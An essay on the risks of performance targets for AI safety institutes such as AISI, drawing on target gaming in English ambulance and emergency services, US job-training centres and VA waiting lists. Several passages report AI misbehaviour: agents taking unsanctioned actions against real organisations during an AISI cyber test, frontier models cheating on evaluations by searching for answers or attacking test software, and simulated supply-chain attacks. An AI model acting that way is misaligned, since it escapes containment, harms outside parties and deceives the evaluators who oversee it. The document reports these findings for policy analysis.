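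English hospitals had some of the best performance measures in the public sector, but even those were unreliable. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of emergency patients getting through the department within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Ambulance services had a target for reaching life-threatening emergencies, but the share of calls that each service put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Most aspects of clinical quality had no usable data. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

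### Why the outcome is so hard to observe

An AI safety institute's performance is harder to measure than a hospital's, because nobody can count the attacks and accidents it prevents. The worst disasters are also too rare for a count of them to be a useful measure.

Bevan and Hood describe a mild version of this problem in surgery. About 2% of patients die, so a surgeon who performs 100 operations a year would expect two deaths, and one more would raise the rate by half. Adjusting for how ill the patients were does not solve this.

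Rarer events make it even harder to judge an institute by outcomes, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 5% a year, and an excellent institute halves it to 2.5%. The chance of ten years without an attack would be about 60% without the institute and 78% with it. Ten years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the institute had worked, and an attack in year four wouldn't prove that it had failed.

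Smaller harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, are common enough to be counted. But the amount of fraud also depends on banks, the police and the price of AI models, and an institute with about 100 technical staff would have only a minor influence on it.

It is also hard to say who deserves credit for preventing a harm. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI measures how fast AI models' cyber capabilities are improving and then works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes advice to businesses. If a company follows the advice and survives an attack, AISI, the NCSC and the company's own engineers all contributed. Credit is also shared when AISI finds a weak safeguard and a developer repairs it.

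### Seven things an institute could count

Since the outcome cannot be measured, any practical indicator would have to measure a step that comes before it. The table lists the most likely candidates.

| Indicator | What it captures | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | The amount of testing | The depth of each test and the importance of the model | Developers, and governments that can restrict access |
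| Vulnerabilities reported | Skill at finding weaknesses | Severity, and safeguards that held | The institute, and developers through the quality of their safeguards |
| Share of fixes adopted | Whether developers act on findings | Whether the fix works, and problems with no known fix | Developers |
| Days from access to report | Speed | Accuracy, and warnings given in private | Mostly the institute |
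| Papers and citations | Contribution to research | Confidential work | The institute, its co-authors and other researchers |
| Use of Inspect | Whether other testers want the software | The quality of the tests they run with it | Outside users |
| Policy decisions informed | Influence on government | Whether the decision was right | Ministers and officials |

The number of models an institute has tested depends on how it defines a model. In the spring of 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, then received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in its development. The newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The second round of testing was well worth doing, but a count of named models would omit it, while a count of versions would include it along with every trivial update. As early as October 2024,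 AISI listed major updates after release, such as giving a model web search, among the occasions for testing.

DSIT's annual report gives a total of more than 30 models, which is probably cumulative because AISI had already given the same figure for its first two years of work. A cumulative total cannot fall, so it would not show a bad year.

Neither a rise nor a fall in the number of vulnerabilities found is clearly good. If the number falls, the developers' safeguards may have improved or the testers may have got worse. It is also unclear what counts as one vulnerability. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The technique could count as one vulnerability or thousands, depending on whether the scorer counts the technique itself or the jailbreaks it generates.

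It can even be unclear whether an event counts as a success or a failure for an institute. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's report on a cyber challenge that its staff ran 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The incident was a security failure for AISI, whose test had not contained the agents, but it was also one of the institute's more important findings about AI models that year. AISI has since tightened the security of its testing, which is necessary work that would not increase the number of models tested.

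The share of fixes adopted is the closest of the seven measures to an outcome, because a repaired safeguard is a real change that someone can check. Its main weakness is that the institute doesn't control whether the developer makes the repair. An institute would also look worse for raising problems that nobody knows how to solve. AISI has suggested that the more fundamental remedy for models that cheat in tests is to train them not to, though it admits this may not be easy. That recommendation could go unadopted for years, lowering the institute's score, even though it is probably more useful than a dozen small repairs.

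Speed matters because a warning is most useful before a model's release, but the date of a public report does not reliably show when the developer received the results. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published the results on 1 December. Publication came 21 days after testing began and roughly two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. Developers normally see AISI's results before the public does, so OpenAI may not have received them late, even though the report came after launch.

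Papers and citations are some evidence of scientific quality, and AISI would do respectably on them. In December 2025, *Science* published AISI's study of how chatbots persuade people. But AISI shares authorship of other work on its public list, including research on poisoned training data with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The projects AISI helps fund, including 60 in the first round of its Alignment Project, will mostly produce papers under other people's names.

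Use of the Inspect software is the best measure in the table, although it is a narrow one. If testers elsewhere keep choosing Inspect when they have alternatives, they presumably find it useful, but they could still run bad tests with it. The number of tests would be a worse measure. AISI also publishes a tool called optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, so an institute that used it well would do fewer runs and learn about as much.

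Ministers fund institutes to influence policy, but somebody has to judge whether a finding influenced a decision. AISI's directors published their letter to Prime Minister Burnham on the day he announced a Cabinet committee on AI. A generous assessor would credit the letter, but a sceptical one would point out that Burnham must have planned the committee beforehand. Ministers can also cite an institute's evidence to support decisions they had already made.

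### The September access dispute

The number of models tested is the figure officials already quote, and of the seven it is probably the one outsiders can change most abruptly. In the autumn of 2026, AISI lost some of its access to new American models and then regained it, for reasons that had little to do with its staff's performance.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that by 9 September Anthropic had withheld the model from AISI without explaining why. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described AISI's reported exclusion from testing these three models as its second blow that month.

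Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners.

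On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news and added that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions. The Telegraph's report came seventeen days after the first press report of the restriction, but the restriction may have lasted longer, and Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before that first report. AISI was testing an unreleased OpenAI model again by 10 November.

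If AISI had been under a target, the dispute could have lowered its count by up to four models, a fifth of the hypothetical target of 20 a year in the earlier example. AISI's staff could not have prevented that loss by working harder.

The loss might not have lowered the total, though. AISI also tests open-weight models, which developers cannot withhold because anyone can download them. In the summer of 2026 it published cyber results for two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A manager who was four models short could have made up the number by testing four more open-weight models. That would be legitimate research, but the count would have looked normal in a month when Britain could not examine some of the most capable new models before release.

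During the dispute, on 28 September, AISI also published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.

Counting tests as a share of the models that developers offer would remove the penalty for a developer's refusal. But an institute that received only two models all year and tested both would score 100%. The measure would also leave out the loss of access, which was the most important change in AISI's testing that autumn.

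### Why test scores are unstable too

Test results are an alternative to counts, and they at least concern how dangerous the models are. But they describe the models rather than the institute, and the scores depend heavily on the testers' choices and on whether the model cheats.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers cyber tests in which a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. Another AI model checked the record of each run for actions outside the rules, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that ran the test. Every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. The measured rates are lower bounds, because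 the model checking the records can miss cheating. Asking the tested models did not help much, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and as far as they know, they have never published one inflated by cheating. But these checks take time, and AISI warned that faster releases could pressure outside testers to skip them. An institute that skipped the checks would test more models and report sooner, which would improve two of the indicators in the table but make its results less trustworthy.

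METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, showed how much a test result can depend on how cheating is counted. It tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman at CAISI, addresses the same problem.

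Scores also depend on how much computing the testers allow, which they usually cap in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap on cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap. An official could therefore make the headline result more or less alarming by choosing the cap.

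In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. AISI could not say precisely by how much, because it was running out of difficult tasks. Only six in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the lower cap.

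AISI has responded by building harder tests, but the models are catching up with those too. Its staff spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, then succeeded in every completed run. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range went from too hard to too easy with almost nothing in between, and the two Astra models' results now differ only in the time and cost of each run.

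Annual reporting depends on comparing one year with the last, which is difficult when a model's test results depend on how many tokens it can use. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its trend estimates so that researchers could compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledged that the cap understates what the newest models can do. Its researchers now run tests at several token budgets and want evaluators to publish the whole curve of results. This is better science, but a curve is much harder to turn into a target than a single number. If AISI had to report against a fixed measure every March, it would have a reason to keep using an outdated test so that its results could be compared with last year's.

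### Whether imperfect numbers are still worth having

A supporter of performance reporting could accept all of this and still want the figures published, because they can prompt useful questions as long as nobody treats them as direct measures of performance. If Parliament had received a monthly count of pre-release tests in 2026, a drop in September would have prompted an MP to ask why. The answer, that the White House had intervened, would have been worth knowing. If AISI had been given a target for the number of tests, the same drop would have been recorded as its failure.

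Bevan and Hood's article supports this view up to a point. It cites Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Data can therefore be informative as long as the people who produce them have no reason to change them. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis found that statistical monitoring of deaths in general practices would have identified him in 1988. But that analysis used records from a time when he did not know anyone would analyse them that way. Bevan and Hood thought that if he had known the threshold for suspicion, he would have kept his numbers below it.

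It is difficult to keep figures free of consequences, since any figure a minister likes to quote can start to work as a target. Figures without consequences may also achieve very little. In March 2003, 10% of patients on Scotland's waiting lists, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland had waited more than a year for planned hospital admission, while official figures showed almost none in England.

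That second objection is weaker for AI safety institutes than it was for hospitals. The English targets addressed long queues, a known failure that managers could act on. No comparable failure is known at AISI or CAISI, so less would be lost by publishing figures that put no pressure on anyone.

A bigger worry is that readers will mistake these counts for a measure of safety even when no target exists. An MP reading a one-page summary won't know why a count changed, though the staff who produced it will. AISI could partly explain the number of models tested by listing, on the same page, the models it had requested but not received. In September that list would have been more informative than the count. AISI might hesitate to publish it, because it would have to name the companies whose goodwill it needs for the next test.

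## How targets are gamed

When people's budgets or jobs depend on a count they produce, they have a reason to game it. There is no known case of this at AISI or CAISI, neither of which has had a strong target. The evidence comes from ambulance services, hospitals and job-training centres, where researchers and inspectors could sometimes measure how much gaming occurred and whether the target did good anyway.

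### Three forms of gaming

Bevan and Hood describe three forms of gaming that were common in the Soviet economy, where planners gave every state enterprise a production target.

The ratchet effect occurs when managers hold back because this year's result will become next year's target. A factory director who beat the plan by a quarter would earn some praise and then face a much harder plan. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise Soviet director fulfilled 105% of the plan but never 125%. The factory's figures are accurate, but the planners never learn how much it could produce. The effect depends on managers expecting to be in the same job next year. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found clear ratchet effects in British health service cost targets in the 1990s.

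The threshold effect is the tendency to put in just enough effort to pass a target. Managers get into trouble for missing the target but gain nothing extra by far exceeding it, so they concentrate on cases close to it. Poor performers improve, but good ones have a reason to let their results slip back towards the target.

Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of unmeasured quality. One large English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A parliamentary committee reported that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

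Reducing the threshold effect can worsen the ratchet effect. If officials base each body's target on its own past results, good performers can't let their results fall to a shared target, but they gain a reason to hold back so that their future targets stay low. Setting a single target for everyone removes that reason but again allows good performers to do only as well as the target requires.

### Gaming, falsification and honest reprioritisation

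By 2005, family doctors in England had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and many surgeries had responded by refusing to book appointments any further ahead. Their records could be accurate, since everyone who got an appointment got it within 48 hours, but a patient who wanted to book for the following week had to keep ringing back. A voter surprised Tony Blair with a question about this during that year's election campaign.

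That was gaming, whereas it would have been falsification if receptionists had altered the appointment dates. A surgery that openly cut back routine check-ups so that doctors could see ill patients sooner would have been reprioritising honestly, because ministers had asked for faster appointments and could see what was given up to provide them.

A useful test for telling gaming from honest reprioritisation is whether the official who set the target would still call the result a success after learning exactly what the staff had done. Gaming fails this test even when every record is true. Bevan and Hood use "gaming" more broadly, to include altering records, and in practice one kind can lead to the other.

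### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

English ambulance services had to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 2000–01, only three services did. The health department then made the target a key part of the star ratings, public scores that could lead to a chief executive losing their job. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that 26 of the 31 services reported meeting the target by 2004–05. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had the same target without the ratings, and each reached fewer than 60% of such calls in time.

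Health inspectors, including Hamblin, checked how English ambulance services had recorded their response times. If times are recorded accurately, the number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, with no jump at eight minutes. In about a third of services, there were too many calls just under eight minutes and too few just over. Where the jump was clear, the inspectors used the number of calls that took seven to eight minutes to predict how many should have taken eight to nine. In most of the cases they judged significant, the recorded number fell outside the range they would expect by chance. Staff had "corrected" the times by hand. One service had a spike at every whole minute, which came from rounding rather than gaming.

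These corrections explain only a small part of the improvement. The inspectors estimated that the largest raised a service's result by at most 6%, whereas performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999.

The 6% covers only one kind of manipulation. Services also decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening and began timing their responses at different points. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues classified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, but inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Bevan and Hamblin considered these loose definitions more troubling than the corrected times. Nobody has estimated how much the definitions inflated the results.

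Services were slower to reach less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target. In each of the five years, only one service reached 75% of these calls within eight minutes. The calls had a longer time limit, but it carried little weight in the ratings, and the number of services that met it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04.

Some services also allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes. This could be an honest change in priorities, since it gets help to more patients quickly. But rural patients would wait longer, and Bevan and Hamblin doubted that the policy's designers would have found that acceptable.

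The practice continued after it was exposed. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one service contacted fraud investigators, an audit found that six of the 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. Auditors later found that control room staff in Wiltshire had changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since then.

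### The four-hour limit in emergency departments

English emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood list several ways hospitals gamed this target in its early years. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the measurement period. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed help for other seriously ill people. A related target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, so some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

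The same target appears to have saved lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the required share was 95%, and a hospital that missed it in a given week was fined about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what it earned from an average patient.

The researchers had no data from before the target, and every English hospital was subject to it, so they relied on the pattern of departure times. Departures spiked sharply just before four hours. The team fitted a smooth curve to visits shorter than three hours or longer than 400 minutes, which they assumed the target did not affect, and used it to estimate how long the other visits would have lasted without the target. They made similar estimates for admissions, costs and deaths, and adjusted for some slower, more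 complicated cases that the target had moved into the group leaving before four hours.

The target shortened visits by an estimated 21 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected. In this group, deaths within 30 days fell by 14%, or about 0.4 percentage points. The reduction in deaths narrowed to about 3% after a year.

Gruber and colleagues also found signs of gaming. The target raised the share of patients whom hospitals admitted by about 12%, but the extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or time on the wards. Many seem to have been placeholders that ended a patient's recorded wait. The government still paid hospitals for each one, and total costs rose by about 5%. Even so, the researchers estimated that an extra year of life cost about $43,000, slightly above the range that Britain's health service normally accepts and well below common American benchmarks.

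Shorter waits are the most likely reason for the fall in deaths. The most seriously ill patients had the largest cuts in waiting time and the largest falls in mortality, but no larger rise in admissions. When the wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but the fall in deaths was about the same. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers cautioned that these comparisons do not prove cause and effect. A later study of more than five million English patients also linked longer waits to more deaths. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

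The mortality estimate depends on staff not having chosen healthier patients to hurry through. The researchers tested this with facts that a doctor's decision could not change, such as age and arrival by ambulance, and found no important difference. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. Altered records are also an unlikely explanation. The researchers checked the last digits of the recorded times for suspicious patterns and concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of the times.

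The target could have led to gaming and still reduced deaths. Most of the gaming that Bevan and Hood describe took place around 2002 to 2005, several years before the visits that Gruber and colleagues studied. Hospitals recorded arrivals as patients came in, so the later study could not measure harm to people waiting in an ambulance outside, or to people elsewhere waiting for that ambulance. For patients inside the department, though, Gruber and colleagues have the better evidence on whether the target helped. The reports of gaming show that it happened but rarely show how much harm it did.

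### Job-training centres and the day of counting

The federal job-training programme that Congress set up in 1982 shows what can happen when staff choose when to count a result. More than 620 local centres trained poor and unemployed Americans. Courty and Marschke (2003) explain in *Making Government Accountable* that the programme was meant to raise trainees' long-term earnings, but measuring this properly was slow and expensive. An experiment at just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The Labor Department instead measured the share of trainees who had a job on the day their centre closed their case. Centres that beat their standard received modest budget increases.

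Under an earlier programme, centres had kept some unsuccessful trainees enrolled for two or three years after last contact, so that they never counted as failures. The department now required centres to close a case once a trainee had gone 90 days without training. The rule prevented the longest delays, but centres could still put off closing a case for up to three months.

Centres used those months to get the best figures they could. On average, they closed a case immediately if the trainee had a job when training ended. If not, they waited and closed the case as soon as the trainee found one. They closed the remaining cases on the last permitted day. Courty and Marschke calculated that the reported employment rate would have been about 20% lower if centres had counted everyone on the last day of training.

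Some of that delay may have helped people, if staff used the time to find them work. Staff behaviour at the end of the financial year is harder to excuse. Centres that were well above their standard, or too far below to reach it, tended to close their unsuccessful cases before the year ended, when those cases were unlikely to change whether they met the standard. A centre only just above its standard had a reason to keep such cases open until the next year.

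This practice seems to have hurt trainees. The centres that manipulated timing most also produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee, perhaps because staff spent time tracking dates that they could have spent training people. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke concluded that the practice had harmed the programme's true goal.

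In 1990 the department began to measure employment three months after a case closed. In a survey by Courty and Marschke, nine of the 11 administrators who answered the relevant questions said that their staff had started monitoring trainees throughout those three months. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees until the check. This probably helped some people stay in work. But every administrator said that contact ended after the third month, so the new rule may mainly have moved the date on which trainees needed to have a job.

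Another common worry about the programme was cream skimming, in which centres choose applicants who would probably find work anyway. *The Performance of Performance Standards* found that cream skimming had small effects on efficiency. The larger problem was that the short-term measures were only weakly related to long-term results, and sometimes the relationship was negative.

### The Phoenix waiting lists

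The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs its own hospitals and clinics, and until 2014 its employees' performance contracts included a goal of scheduling appointments within 14 days. That year, whistle-blowers alleged that managers in Phoenix, Arizona, were hiding long waits and that patients had died as a result.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) compared reported waits with medical and scheduling records for a sample of 226 new patients in Phoenix. The official data showed an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the true average was 115 days. The data also showed that 43% had waited more than 14 days, while the real share was about 84%. At least a quarter of these patients had received some other care in the meantime, such as in the emergency room. Phoenix's leaders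 had used the understated waits in their performance appraisals, which could affect their pay and awards.

The computer measured the wait from the date when the patient wanted to be seen. One common method was to find the next free appointment, which might be months away, and enter that day as the patient's desired date, so that the recorded wait was zero. Of 79 employees whom investigators interviewed, 30 said they had entered the wrong desired date, and 11 said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days or been told to.

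Other patients were never counted. About 1,400 veterans were on the official electronic waiting list in April 2014. The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), identified more than 3,500 others who were waiting but were not on that list, many of them on unofficial lists. Some staff had kept printouts of patients' details in their desks for days or weeks.

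The allegation about deaths was harder to settle. Forty patients had died while on the official list over about a year. The investigators reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found clinically significant delays in care for 28, six of whom had died. They could not conclusively say that late or poor care had caused any of the deaths.

By August 2014 the inspector general had opened investigations at 93 sites and confirmed that the manipulation seen in Phoenix was widespread. The office had already published 18 reports on scheduling failures and long waits since 2005. In 2013 a senior official waived the requirement for directors to certify each year that their facilities were following the scheduling rules.

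Most of this was falsification, because the recorded waits were wrong. English hospitals had altered some waiting lists too, but they had also treated more patients. A clerk in Phoenix could not create an appointment but could easily change a date. After the interim report, the acting secretary removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts.

### What a met target tells an outsider

Suppose a minister reads that an ambulance service reached 76% of its most urgent calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood point out that at least four situations could produce such a figure.

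The minister sees 76% in four different cases, and cannot tell them apart without knowing how honest the managers are. The service may be doing well in every respect. It may have reached urgent calls quickly by neglecting other patients. It may have met the wording of the target in a way that defeats its purpose, like the hospitals that renamed their trolleys. Or it may have missed the target and hidden the failure by exploiting a vague definition or inventing response times.

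Researchers can sometimes detect gaming afterwards. *A General Test of Gaming*, by Courty and Marschke, proposes comparing a measure with the organisation's true goal before and after the measure starts to count. If the two were closely related before and become less so afterwards, staff are probably gaming the measure. Courty and Marschke found evidence of this in data from a public organisation. The test would be difficult to use on an AI safety institute, because it requires an independent measure of the true goal.

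### An invented example with 1,000 evaluator-days

Suppose an AI safety institute has 1,000 evaluator-days a year, where an evaluator-day is one person's work for one day. A thorough test of an AI model takes 50 evaluator-days and a quick one takes 20. Without a target, the institute chooses to run 20 thorough tests, which uses all of its time.

A minister now requires the institute to test 30 models a year. The most thorough way to comply is to run 13 thorough tests and 17 quick ones, which takes 990 days. The number of models tested rises by half, while the number of thorough tests falls by about a third. The table shows the largest number of thorough tests the institute could run at each target level.

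| Models tested | Thorough tests | Quick tests | Days used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 13 | 17 | 990 |
| 35 | 10 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 6 | 34 | 980 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |

The target of 30 isn't necessarily harmful. If every model is equally likely to have a serious flaw, the institute will find more flaws than before as long as a quick test catches at least 42% of what a thorough one would. But some models matter much more than others, and the most dangerous abilities may take the longest to uncover. Using quick tests to reach the target is honest reprioritisation if the director tells the minister that 17 of the tests were quick and explains what they could miss, but it is output distortion if the annual report lists 30 "evaluations" and the minister assumes they are all like last year's.

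A ratchet, in which a good result raises the next target, would give the director a reason to hide spare capacity. Suppose new software saves 100 days in one year only, perhaps because the next generation of models is harder to test. The institute could use the time for five more quick tests and report 35 models. If the minister then made 35 the new target, the institute would have to meet it without the extra 100 days, using only 1,000, and thorough tests would fall from 13 to 10. A sensible director would report 30 and use the extra days to turn three quick tests into thorough ones. That might be better for safety, but the minister would not learn that the institute could have tested more models.

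A deadline creates a different problem. Suppose that in early March the institute has finished 13 thorough tests and 14 quick ones, leaving 70 days of work before the year ends. A developer then offers a powerful new model that deserves a thorough test. That would leave time for only one quick test and bring the year's total to 29 models, while three quick tests would bring it to 30. To reach 30, the director could give the new model a quick test, or postpone it until April and test three minor models first. Postponing it would also give next year's count an early start, much as job-training centres moved cases from one year to the next, but the developer might release the model in the meantime.

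### What would ease or restrain gaming at the institutes

Bevan and Hood argue that gaming depends on both motive and opportunity. By that reasoning, the institutes would offer plenty of opportunity.

Much of the institutes' work is secret. They test unreleased models under agreements with companies, and publishing every detail of a biological or cyber test could help an attacker. A member of Parliament could therefore learn that AISI had tested a model without learning how thoroughly. The developer would know more, but it might have little reason to complain about a light test.

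Few outsiders could judge the quality of a test even if they saw it. Gaming would also be hard to detect because an institute would run so few tests. Inspectors caught ambulance services because each had recorded so many calls that a jump at the eight-minute target stood out. An institute running about 30 tests a year, all different, would leave no such pattern.

The department in charge may not want to look closely either. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of the data behind the English star ratings, and noted that a cynic might see this as deliberate, since ministers wanted good results too. *Collaborative gaming* describes how a government department and its agency can both want a programme to look successful, and so adjust the targets or measurements together. Its case studies come from Sweden's employment department and public employment service. In Britain, a department that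 had promised the prime minister 30 tested models might not check whether the last five were tested thoroughly.

The institutes also have some protection against gaming. Bevan and Hood call people "saints" if they report their own failures without being asked. A London hospital did this in 2000, when it twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and voluntarily suspended the work. AISI did something similar when it published an account of the incident in which agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations online, though it had no target to miss at the time. Bevan and Hood warn that honest managers may start to game once they see that honesty loses them money or status and gaming does not.

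AI researchers are probably a stronger safeguard against gaming than hospital clerks, because they can easily find work at companies and so risk less by objecting. One of the two main complainants in Phoenix was a retired doctor, although the other still ran a clinic there. But researchers may leave without warning anyone, and confidentiality agreements could limit what they can say. If the people who object most leave first, the institute could also become more willing to game its figures.

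Outside testers can repeat some of the work once a model is public, so an institute that missed an obvious danger would risk embarrassment. This should discourage careless testing of the best-known models, though probably not of minor ones that nobody else examines. Scrutiny also needs someone with the power to act on it. The inspector general's 18 reports on veterans' care were all public, but the problems continued.

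Inventing a test result would seriously breach scientific standards, and colleagues would have a good chance of noticing. Shallower testing is more likely because it doesn't require anyone to lie. A researcher who would resign over an invented result might still agree that a small model needs only 20 days of testing, and in some cases that would be correct.

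## How measured work crowds out long-horizon research

A target for the number of tests could crowd out an institute's long-horizon research even if nobody manipulates the figures. That research is the easiest work to postpone because nobody expects to finish it within the year.

### Why a weak reward can be the best one

The standard economic model of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* starts from an argument about whether to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills tested, and that a fixed salary would do less damage than a bonus for the measurable part of the job.

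In most earlier models, the worker had a single task, so a bigger reward produced more useful effort, and its main drawback was the financial risk to the worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a worker with several tasks and limited attention. In their model, people like working up to a point, so they do a fair amount of work for a fixed wage and divide their time however the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for one task, an hour on that task pays more than an hour on any other, and a worker who cares only about pay and effort stops doing the unmeasured work altogether. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the employer should pay no bonus.

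Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily see whether the builder finished on time but can't measure care or helpful advice. A bonus for finishing on time would therefore lead to fast, careless work.

The model also gives a formula for the best reward when the employer can measure only one of two tasks:

best reward = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + a term for risk)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. The risk term grows when the measure is noisy or the worker dislikes uncertain pay. If the two tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward is smaller, possibly negative. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative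 and the best reward is larger.

Some companies do behave this way. Burger King and McDonald's franchisees owned their businesses and paid the chain at most 10% of sales. Managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the chain usually got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by arguing that a manager with a sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a business that belonged to someone else. This evidence only shows how firms write contracts, though, and the contracts could have other explanations.

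The directors of AISI and CAISI do not earn a bonus for each test, but the number of tests they report could still affect their budgets, reputations and jobs. Many of the institutes' researchers presumably care about research for its own sake, so unlike the worker in the model, they would not abandon it completely. A milder version of the model is therefore more realistic for an institute.

### A worked case with 100 units of staff time

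Suppose an institute's director divides 100 units of staff time between testing (t) and research (r), and the public value of the work is 10√t + 10√r. The square roots represent diminishing returns: four times as much testing is only twice as valuable, because the first tests find the most obvious problems. Testing and research are equally valuable in this example, so the best split is 50–50. Each produces a value of 70.7, for a total of 141.4.

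The institute must now publish a yearly measure of its testing but not of its research. The director still cares about both, but gives testing twice its former weight because next year's budget may depend on it. The director therefore tries to maximize 20√t + 10√r. The total is highest when one more unit of time would add as much in testing as in research, or 10/√t = 5/√r, so testing gets four times as much time as research.

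At this 80–20 split, the value of testing rises by 26%, to 89.4. The value of research falls by 37%, and the total falls by 5%, to 134.2. The annual report would show the 26% improvement but not the loss. The table gives results for other weights.

| Weight on testing, relative to research | Time on testing | Time on research | Value of testing | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
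| 1.5 | 69 | 31 | 83.2 | 138.7 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 89.4 | 134.2 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 94.9 | 126.5 |
| Only testing matters | 100 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

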